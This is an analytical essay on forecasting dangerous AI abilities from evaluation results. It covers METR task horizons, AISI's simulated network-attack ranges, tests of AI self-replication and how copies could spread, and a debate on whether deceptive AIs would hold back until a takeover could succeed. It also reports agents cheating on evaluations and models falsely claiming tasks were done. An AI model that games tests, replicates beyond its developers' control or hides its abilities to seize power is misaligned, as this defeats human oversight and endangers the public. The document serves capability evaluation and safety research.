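METR's results for GPT-5 strongly support this objection. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its horizon on the older suite, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all these tasks had the same constant hazard, six attempts would give six identical results on only 3% to 7% of them. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across the models in METR's data, where all attempts had the same result for 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

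If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the third of tasks with mixed results, then two thirds of its failures on tasks of this length came from tasks it never completed. Random slips on tasks within its ability would account for at most the remaining third of failures.

However, six failures in a row do not show that a model lacks a skill. A model with a true success rate of 39% will fail six times in a row 5% of the time, and a model with a rate below 10% will usually do so. Large differences in difficulty can also produce the pattern without any missing skill. Suppose three tasks are equally long, but the expected number of fatal errors is 0.07 on the first, 0.7 on the second and 7 on the third. The model will complete them about 93%, 50% and 0.1% of the time, so in six attempts at each it will probably always complete the first, sometimes the second and never the third. As the model improves,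 its success rate on the third task will pass through the same middle range as its rate on the second.

The two explanations have different consequences for early warning. If a model fails because it makes too many errors, its success rate on the task climbs over several doublings of the time horizon, and an evaluator who runs enough trials can detect the ability when the model succeeds only once in a hundred attempts. If it fails because it lacks a skill, the success rate can jump when a new model acquires that skill. The time-horizon plot would look the same in both cases, because it can rise smoothly while success on single tasks jumps, as long as different tasks jump at different times.

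METR published a little evidence on how results on single tasks change from one model to the next. Its suite had six public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not complete every time. The table shows how Opus 4.6 did on them about two and a half months later.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which of several options does worse | 0% | 0% |
| Finding a formula that fits data | 0% | 83% |
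| Training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Answering programming-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Working out a small scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

The horizon grew by a factor of about 2.4 between these models. If the hazard were constant, that growth would raise the success rate on a task from 25% to 56%, and a rise from 25% to 86% would require a factor of nine. Success rates on five of the six tasks rose more than a constant hazard would predict, and two of those tasks went from no successes to success on all or nearly all attempts.

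These tasks were bound to show unusually large gains, because METR listed them to explain why Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to about 7 when the public tasks are left out. Four of the five that improved involve optimising a result, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Each task was attempted only a few times, so a recorded success rate of 0% could reflect a true rate of 10% or 20%. Even so, the results show that a task can go from apparent failure to reliable success between consecutive models while the overall trend is fast but more gradual.

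Overall, the evidence fits a mixture of hazard curves better than any single curve. Differences between tasks explain much of the apparent fall in the hazard, and models probably can't complete some tasks until they gain a missing skill. A time horizon can therefore forecast roughly what share of 16-hour software tasks the next model will complete, but it is a poor guide to whether the model will complete a particular one.

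Evaluators can't tell from pass-or-fail results which tasks are close to being solved, because the results don't record how far a failed attempt got. Zhao recommends that evaluators who already repeat their tests also note whether each run is still correct at checkpoints fixed in advance. If an agent gets further with every new model but never finishes, it is making too many errors, whereas an agent that always stops at the same place is more likely to be missing a skill.

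## A 32-step simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a test called "The Last Ones" that records how far each failed attempt got. It is a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which researchers test attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a company network of about 20 computers in four segments. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. An AI agent starts with access to the network and an objective, and has to find and carry out the whole attack by itself.

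The range is easier to attack than most real targets. Nobody defends the network, it lacks common defensive software, and the agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore concludes only that a model that completes the range can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone gives it access.

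### Results up to July 2026

| Model | Date | Average steps completed | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 11 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

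Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It failed on AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network rather than the industrial part. Some weeks later, AISI received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 runs. It also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version, though that difference could be luck. A developer can evidently increase a dangerous ability noticeably without releasing a new model.

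By July, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The best two finished in 6 and 7 of 10 runs. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished once. The leading US models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps.

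Scores like these need some caution because agents sometimes break the rules. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and the same month agents in one of its tests acted against real people and organisations.

### What the formula predicts

The average number of completed steps is enough to fit the formula pⁿ. If every step succeeds with probability p and a run ends at the first failure, the chance of completing at least k steps is pᵏ. Adding these chances for all 32 steps gives the average number completed:

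p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p)

For Opus 4.6, setting this equal to 16 gives a p of about 0.953, so p³², the chance of completing all 32 steps, is about 22%. Agents on the range can retry a step, so p is the chance of getting past a step before getting permanently stuck or running out of budget. The predictions in the next table are new calculations, not figures from AISI.

| Model | Average steps | Fitted p | Predicted to finish | Actually finished | Average steps in failed runs: predicted | Average steps in failed runs: actual |
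|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0.953 | 22% | 0 of 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 0.958 | 25% | 1 of 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 0.976 | 46% | 3 of 10 | 13 | 18 |

Each model finished less often than predicted, but ten runs are too few to rule out the formula for any one of them. A model with a 22% chance of finishing will fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time, and a model with a 46% chance will finish three times or fewer about 25% of the time. The combined results are harder to explain by luck, because the formula predicts about nine finishes in the 30 runs and there were four, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The leading US models' average of 28.5 steps implies a p of 0.993 and an 80% chance of finishing, which is again somewhat above the best observed results.

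The last two columns suggest that the early steps are easier than the later ones. Mythos Preview's ten runs completed about 220 steps in total. The three that finished account for 96 of them, so the seven that failed averaged about 18 steps each. If every step were equally risky, many runs would end in the first few steps, and the failed ones would average only 13. Instead, all three models usually got well into the attack before failing.

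### Hard steps and token budgets

In the extreme case, a single hard step could produce Mythos Preview's results. Suppose every run completes the first 18 steps, 30% of runs get past the 19th, and all of those finish the attack. Runs would then average 22 steps and 30% would finish, as observed. In that case, the number of steps would not explain the steep rise.

The published averages can't distinguish this from several moderately hard steps, since failed runs that stopped at steps 8 and 28 would also average 18. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), provides some evidence of particular obstacles, because it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that such a result doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

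A stalled agent may also need more tokens. AISI let each run use up to 100 million, and the first version of Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined how five models' progress on the range varied with tokens used. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 Codex were still improving at the limit. The older Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, and the later version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high one without completing every run. Opus 4.6 completed no runs within this budget but might have with a larger one, whereas the later Mythos Preview's remaining failures probably have another cause.

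Larger token budgets can make success rates rise much more steeply when every step must succeed. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a step on each try, and failed tries do no harm. With up to five tries per step, it completes 97% of steps and 36% of 32-step attacks. With up to ten, it completes 99.9% of steps and 97% of attacks. Doubling the budget would take the same model from usually failing to almost always succeeding. This works only if earlier failures don't lower the chance of success on the next try, and extra tries don't help with a step the model doesn't know how to do.

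Runs with large budgets are inexpensive. AISI calculates that a full run with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85 at advertised prices. With GLM-5.2, it cost an estimated $46. Both figures are far below van Adrichem and colleagues' estimate for a leading model, so measuring success rates well below one in ten is more practical than their estimate suggests.

### Better skills or a long chain?

The jump from no completed attacks to three in ten could be a conjunction effect, in which ordinary progress on each step adds up to a complete attack, or the skills themselves could have improved unusually fast. AISI's narrow tasks help distinguish these explanations because each tests one skill in a self-contained exercise, such as taking a program apart to see how it works. In many of them, the model must find a hidden piece of text called a flag.

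No model could complete AISI's expert-level flag tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of success at each of the range's 32 steps, it would finish about one run in 24,000, but it finished three in ten. Most steps on the range must be much easier than an expert-level task, or easier to retry. The steps take an expert less than 40 minutes on average.

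Trends in the narrow tasks are more informative. AISI uses these tasks to calculate a model's 80% time horizon, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, close to the 4.2 months it calculates from METR's software tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends, and AISI says it is unclear whether they are a one-off break or the start of a faster trend.

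It is hard to say how far above the trend the two models are, because AISI had too few long tasks to find their limits. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI had few human timings for those. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 always completed five, and always completed the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. These near-perfect scores give only a lower bound on each model's horizon. But the tasks don't require a model to carry out a 32-step attack, so gains on them are good evidence that the skills improved.

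The fitted values of p give a rough estimate of how much of the rise in completion rate came from the existing trend and how much from a jump in skills. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which came out about two months apart, per-step error halved from 4.7% to 2.4%. If the chance of failure is constant, halving the error doubles the time horizon, which should have taken 4.7 months on AISI's trend. If the error had fallen only at that pace, the predicted completion rate would have risen from 22% in February to 32% in April. With the actual drop in error, the formula predicts 46%. By this calculation, models would have started to complete the range at around this time even without a jump in skills, and the jump made the rise roughly twice as large. The split is only approximate because the formula overstates how often these models finish.

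Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reached a similar view of the skills in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). However, the index includes AISI's ranges, which Epoch AI lists among the tests that contributed most to Mythos Preview's lead, so it is not an independent check on the range.

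The improvement was also uneven. Epoch AI found a large advance in exploit development, or turning a known software weakness into a working attack. The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear, because companies found many more after Mythos Preview's release but also spent far more on the search. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

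The range may not have depended on the skill that jumped. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit development with 41 real weaknesses, Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the target program runs, which is the most serious outcome. The leading US models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. Kimi K3 still finished The Last Ones once, so a model can complete the range without being able to do the hardest kind of exploit development in ExploitBench.

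GLM-5.2's results show that good narrow skills are not enough to do well on the range. It did about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 narrow tasks, at all four levels of difficulty, but averaged 11 steps on the range against Opus 4.6's 16. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. The result still resembles what Wang and colleagues found with maths problems, where some models could do each part but not the whole. An evaluator who used only the narrow tasks would have judged GLM-5.2 to be about three months further ahead than one who used the range.

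The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, disputes that there was a jump and argues that the latest models' abilities are in line with long-term trends. Its example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year, and they were largely right. But a good forecast of an average over many separate repairs is little help in predicting when a model will first complete one long attack. AISI's trend lines are more relevant, and the two April models exceeded them.

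### Zero Energy, a harder range

After April, AISI built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

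This is the sharpest rise on any of AISI's ranges. The true success rate could be as low as 78% even after twelve successes in a row, but that would still be a large improvement on a model that always failed. If the hazard rate is constant, a rise this large requires a time horizon many times longer. So either GPT-6 Astra was an enormous advance over GPT-5.6 Sol, or Sol was failing at one or two obstacles that Astra could get past.

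Tests by the AI security company Irregular favour the second explanation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two models on several sets of challenges.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (multi-step attack scenarios) | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber (real software and hardware), easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
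| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

These gains are large, but none takes a success rate from zero to nearly 100%. As with METR's software tasks, the average over many challenges rose moderately, while one task went from never being solved to always being solved. The next such jump may occur on the elite challenges, which neither model solved.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. It cautions that OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks were switched off, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network.

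The lack of a security team matters a great deal in a long attack, because defenders could catch the attacker at any step. By the fitted formula, the leading US models got past 99.3% of steps on The Last Ones, which gives them an 80% chance of finishing all 32. If each step also carried a 2% risk that defenders would notice and shut the attack down, that chance would fall to 42%. At a 10% risk per step, it would be below 3%. Defenders who notice only a small share of an attacker's actions can therefore stop most long attacks, if they respond in time.

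It is still uncertain how often today's agents would reveal themselves to defenders. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges that includes tests of evading defences, found that agents left warning signals under defensive pressure. They also struggled with long sequences of actions after breaking in, and their results varied widely from run to run. These findings are from June and predate the models that solved Zero Energy, so they are better evidence of what defenders can look for than of what the newest models cannot do.

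### The warning that partial progress gave

On The Last Ones, Opus 4.5 completed about 11 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. This progress was a warning, but completion rates would not have shown it, because neither model ever finished. AISI had published results for seven models on its two ranges before it reported on Mythos Preview, so the warning was public.

Someone who extrapolated the number of steps would have expected the first finishes that spring. By the formula, per-step error fell from 7.8% to 4.7% in the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Continuing at that rate for another two months gives an error of 3.1%, an average of about 20 steps and a 36% chance of finishing. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished 3 times in 10. The forecast is this close partly by luck, because the formula predicts too many finishes and the model improved faster than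 the earlier pace, and these two errors happened to cancel out.

Predictions were worse for Zero Energy. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer". The range's designers had consulted the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and had already seen The Last Ones beaten, so inexperience doesn't explain the error. Part of the difficulty may be that a range without a planted route, like a real network, has no ready-made list of steps, which makes it harder to tell how close a failed run came to succeeding.

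Once the result arrived, the National Cyber Security Centre treated it as a warning and said that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Organisations have little time to do this. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected partners, but Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download Kimi K3 by 27 July, less than four months later. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and if a model finishes only one run in ten, an attacker can run it again.

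## Self-replication tested in parts and then as a whole

An AI that can break into computers could use them to run copies of itself. Once copies run on machines that the developer doesn't control, nobody can switch them all off from one place. Self-replication takes several quite different abilities. Researchers tested these separately in 2025 and joined some of them into a chain in 2026, so we can check how much the separate tests revealed about the whole.

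### Four abilities in a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to work out how a machine could fail. They put the failure at the top, its possible causes below it, and the causes of those further down, until each branch ends in something simple enough to test. Branches join in one of two ways. At an AND gate, every event below must happen. At an OR gate, one is enough. If the events are independent, their chances multiply at an AND gate, as they do in a chain of steps. At an OR gate, the chance that at least one of two events happens is

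1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two events with a 50% chance each therefore give 25% at an AND gate and 75% at an OR gate.

In *RepliBench* (April 2025), Black, Stickland and colleagues at AISI used a modified fault tree to work backwards from an AI successfully replicating itself across the internet to the abilities this requires. They concluded that it requires four, which they tested with 86 tasks in 20 families. The table combines their results with those in AISI's *RepliBench* summary.

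| Required ability | What the AI must do | Results in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get hold of the file of learned numbers that makes up the model | Succeeded against simple security, struggled against more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Acquire money or computing power | Good at renting computers and making payments, failed identity checks completely |
| Replicating onto compute | Set up a working copy on a new machine | Struggled to build a robust copy from scratch |
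| Persistence | Keep the copy running and out of human control | Struggled |

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest form of 9. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds on only 6.7% of single attempts scores 50%. If each of the four abilities had an independent 6.7% chance, a model with one try at each would succeed at all four about once in 50,000 times. With ten tries at each, it would succeed at all four about 6% of the time. Ten tries are realistic for renting a computer, but a developer who catches a first attempt to steal weights may not allow a second.

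### What follows from failing one part

AISI concludes from these tests that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself. Developers can use this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. But AISI does not claim that a model that passed every component test could carry out the whole process.

The mathematics supports treating the two differently. Let pᵢ be the chance that part i succeeds during a full attempt. Whether or not the parts are independent, the chance P of success at the whole lies within these limits:

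max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P ≤ min pᵢ

The right-hand side is the success rate of the weakest part, so a model that almost always fails one part will almost always fail the whole. The left-hand side is 1 minus the sum of the parts' failure rates, which soon reaches zero as parts are added. With 20 parts at 95% each, the success rate for the whole could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. Testing the parts separately guarantees even less, because a model may have every skill and still fail to combine them, as some image generators did.

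The upper limit applies only to parts that are really required, and it can be unclear which ones are. For example, an AI must pass an identity check to open a bank account, but it doesn't need to pay for computers if it can take over other people's. The fault tree would show these two options as an OR gate, and the tests of identity checks don't cover the second. The developer's security is also irrelevant to an open-weight model, since anyone can already download the weights.

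A human can supply the missing part too. Black and colleagues write that the ability to replicate could soon emerge through improvements in the remaining areas "or with human assistance". Suppose an AI succeeds at each of three of the four abilities 80% of the time but always fails the fourth because of an identity check. Its chance of replicating is zero. If a person passes the check for it, the same model's chance rises to 51%.

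Identity checks are especially easy to delegate because almost any adult with a valid document can pass one. The helper might be a criminal who wants the AI to spread, or someone the AI has deceived or paid. The models in AISI's tests already had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. The argument that an AI can't self-replicate because it can't do one of the steps is therefore much stronger when that step is also hard for people, or when nobody who could do it would want to.

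Some recorded failures may not reflect inability. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they had not attempted, refuse after noticing that the environment was simulated, and skip subtasks that seemed ethically dubious. Progress on an unrelated product can also remove a barrier. AISI expected scores on the identity check to rise substantially because developers had released better image generators since the tests.

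In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that success on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60%. It found no evidence yet that models attempted replication unprompted. This is fast progress, but an average over tasks can rise even if models haven't improved at the required part they are worst at.

### Palisade's test of a whole chain

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested breaking in and copying together. The paper comes from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities. An agent had to break into a second computer, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and get the copy to answer requests. The table gives the share of runs that reached each stage, leaving out runs in which the model refused.

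| Model | Released | Took control of the target | Copied the weights | Started the copy | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 96% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 91% | 26% | 1% | 0% |
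| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 94% | 81% | 33% | 33% |

In nine months, the success rate of Anthropic's models at the whole self-replication task rose from 6% to 81%, with most of the increase coming between two models released three months apart. A test of hacking alone would not have shown this increase, because even the oldest models almost always broke in. The main obstacle came later in the process and changed from model to model. Opus 4 usually failed to copy the weights. Opus 4.5 usually copied them, but only 23% of the copies it started went on to answer requests. With Opus 4.6, 85% did.

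The last stage was the lagging skill, and it accounts for most of the jump. If Opus 4.5 had matched Opus 4.6 on that stage alone, it would have completed 60% of runs instead of 16%. If it had matched Opus 4.6 on every stage except the last, it would have completed only 22%.

In November 2025, this test would have given a warning about Claude, because the share of its runs that copied the weights had roughly quadrupled. It would have been misleading about OpenAI's models. GPT-5.1 copied the weights less often than GPT-5, perhaps by chance, and neither ever produced a working copy. Four months later, GPT-5.4 produced one in a third of its runs.

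Counting refusals as failures lowers the final rates to 72% for Opus 4.6 and 15% for GPT-5.4. The higher rates better measure what the models can do, but an ordinary user would get results closer to the lower ones.

Among the open-weight models, too, success at one step can be a poor predictor of success at the whole task. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B took control of the target in 81% of runs but produced a working copy in only 13%. Qwen3.6-27B took control less often, in 58% of runs, but produced a working copy more often, in 33%. When the Qwen models failed during copying, it was usually because they ran out of room for text or a file transfer timed out. Air and colleagues don't regard these as limits of ability, so better software around the same models might raise their success rates considerably.

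### The parts that Palisade left out

Palisade's chain is shorter than the one in RepliBench, and several of its links were easier.

| RepliBench's required ability | What Palisade tested |
|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Little. The files were already on the agent's machine, and Claude and GPT copied Qwen's weights instead of their own |
| Obtaining resources | Only a break-in at a named, deliberately weak computer that was powerful enough to run the model |
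| Replicating onto compute | Yes |
| Persistence | No. Nobody tried to find or remove the copies |

The 81% for Opus 4.6 is therefore the rate at which Claude installed a different company's model on a machine the researchers had chosen. The Qwen models, by contrast, copied themselves. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to machines in the US, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible but doesn't measure how often one would succeed. At 33% per machine, three successes in a row would occur about 4% of the time.

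None of the targets had the defences of a real company network. Air and colleagues also think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding vulnerable servers that have suitable chips, which their agents never had to do. If they are right, the step most likely to fail in practice is one they didn't test, and we can infer little from the 81% about the whole process. *SOCK* (2025) had already objected that earlier replication experiments often left out persistence and the cost of computing.

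Palisade's result still weakens the argument that agents can't self-replicate because they fail identity checks. The agents got a computer without money, a bank account or an identity document. A safety case based on that failure would also have needed evidence that agents couldn't hijack a computer, but they could hijack weakly defended ones.

In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, calls the experiment a sequence of fairly standard intrusion tasks. Watkins doubts that something as powerful as Mythos could currently replicate, given the resources it needs, and worries more about criminals who use AI agents to speed up familiar attacks. The need for resources is a good reason to doubt that an AI will soon spread by itself, but a criminal could help one replicate by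 choosing the targets and supplying the computers it would otherwise have to find.

### How many copies each copy makes

The omitted parts matter even more for spreading than for making a single copy. If each copy tries to replicate onto m suitable machines before somebody removes it, and succeeds on each with probability p, it makes mp new copies on average. The population tends to die out if mp is below one, but can grow exponentially if mp is above one.

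The table shows what this would mean at three success rates from Palisade's tests of Claude. The calculations are new and assume that every copy is as capable as the first.

| Success rate per target | New copies per copy, 1 target each | New copies per copy, 10 targets each | Average size of the fifth generation, 10 targets each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.06 | 0.6 | less than 0.1 |
| 16% | 0.16 | 1.6 | about 10 |
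| 81% | 0.81 | 8.1 | about 35,000 |

If each copy has ten targets, a modest rise in the success rate p can turn a population that dies out into one that grows. If each copy has only one target, the population dies out even at an 81% success rate. The number of targets depends on how well the AI finds machines and avoids removal, abilities that Palisade left out.

How fast defenders would react is disputed. Watkins expects that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would attract attention. Air and colleagues reply that companies that run AI routinely move files this large, and that making a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes while companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion. Ten days is enough for at least 240 attempts, so on those figures the AI would run out of suitable machines long before the ten days were up.

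Retrying also makes up for unreliable agents. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes single agents as unreliable at breaking in, but the many active copies keep returning to difficult targets until an attack succeeds. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, reports that an agent with the same three stages succeeds about 80% of the time at finding a weakness, 53% at exploiting it and 88% at replicating. Multiplied together, these rates give about 37% for a full attack. The 88% depended partly on ready-made tools for the replication steps, so humans again supplied part of the skill.

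### Cheap devices and small models

A replicator that could run on household electronics would have far more targets than one that needs a server. Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined that possibility at Anthropic in October, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole process in a simplified test. It reached all eight machines on a simulated network in four of five trials.

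Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The test behind that forecast left out important parts of self-replication. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the target machines required no login, which the researchers say makes their result an upper bound on real success. The model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports a harsher criticism from Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, who wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim.

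Kurtzer is right that nobody has shown a small model breaking into a household device, installing itself there and spreading further. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a 26-billion-parameter model did run across 15 television boxes, but it produced only 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, 100,000 tokens of work would take three days. Anthropic's and Palisade's experiments each show something the other doesn't, but one can't multiply their success rates because they used different models on different machines.

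The success rates may also change as copies spread. In one experiment that Nolan describes, small models wrote notes for later copies. The first generation completed the setup task 45% of the time, and the best later generation completed it 84% of the time. A test that starts from scratch each time would not measure this improvement.

RepliBench gave a useful warning in April 2025. It identified setting up working copies as a weakness, and AISI wrote that the situation could change rapidly, which it did over the following year. But testing the parts separately could not show which of the missing abilities an attacker could do without. To learn that, evaluators have to keep revising the tree as new routes and helpers appear, run the whole chain, and count the stages each attempt reaches.

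Developers now have fewer formal commitments to act on the results of self-replication tests. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy once treated autonomous replication as a threshold for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped it. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer delays a model's release.

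## Would failed takeover attempts come before a successful one?

The self-replication tests showed how far each AI could get because researchers had told it to try. But a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, would decide for itself when to attempt a takeover (permanently taking power away from humans). If it expected to fail, it might not try, and there would be no partial attempts to learn from.

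### The exchange between Hubinger, Shah and Kokotajlo

An early debate about this took place in the comments on *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger expected the advanced AIs in use at any one time to be very similar. Training a model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use copies of an existing one, and those that train their own will imitate whatever has worked. Developers will also use each generation of AI to help build the next. If the first advanced AI is deceptive and nobody notices during training, the others will probably be deceptive too. They could wait, then act together when humans could not recover. Hubinger therefore expected no warning shot for deception, meaning a case where a deployed model causes obvious harm in the real world.

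Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, replied that this conclusion requires a discontinuity, in which AIs as a group go from barely able to deceive anyone to able to carry out a coordinated takeover, with nothing visible in between. Shah listed five ways a warning could arise, and Hubinger answered most of them.

| Possible source of a warning | Hubinger's view |
|---|---|
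| An AI too incompetent to count as aligned or misaligned does something bad, and this makes clear that stronger ones would deceive people | Does not really demonstrate a deceptive model |
| A misaligned AI tries a deceptive plan and people catch it | Less likely if similar AIs act together, because a coordinated attempt is harder to bungle |
| A misaligned AI faces replacement and tries a plan that it knows will probably fail | Less likely if its replacement would have similar goals |
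| A human convincingly demonstrates that an AI is misaligned | Just as likely, but not a warning shot, since the AI has done no harm |
| Another AI demonstrates it | Less likely if all the AIs are alike, as Shah agreed |

Shah also saw no reason to expect an AI that can deceive to be good at hiding that it can. People deceive one another long before they could take over a country, and everyone knows this happens.

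Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued that even if this progress is smooth, failed takeover attempts may not come first as warnings. He distinguished three skills: taking over, deceiving people, and judging whether one could currently take over. If AIs become good at deception and this judgment before they can take over, they will not try until they are likely to succeed. The first attempt may then work, even though all three skills grew gradually.

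Kokotajlo compared this to a ship whose captain suspects the crew might mutiny. The mutineers will keep quiet until morale is low enough, the captain is unpopular enough, and enough sailors know that others feel the same. Resentment can grow a little every day without the captain seeing a failed mutiny.

But mutineers have to recruit one another. If each of ten sailors they approach has a 5% chance of telling the captain, the plot has only about a 60% chance of staying secret. Copies of a single AI might not need to recruit one another, because each could work out what the others would do. This is one reason Hubinger's claim about similarity matters so much.

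Shah accepted that the first real takeover attempt might succeed, but did not think one could infer much about the future from this. Shah had smaller warnings in mind, such as an AI tricking a chief executive into handing over the company's money. Kokotajlo objected that the executive would try to recover the money and shut the AI down, so an AI with larger ambitions would hold back. An AI might still steal if it had only a short-term goal, or if the money could protect it from shutdown.

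To pin down the disagreement, Shah estimated the chance of a warning at each level of severity.

| Severity | Shah's example | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with little effect on caution | A robot hand moves in front of a ball so that it appears to grasp it | Already happened |
| Minor, with some damage, mostly to reputation | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that its user would disapprove | 95% |
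| Moderate, comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major, with a lot of damage | An AI blows up an "enemy building" after hiding the plan from its own users | 60% |
| Failed attempt to take over the world | – | 20% |

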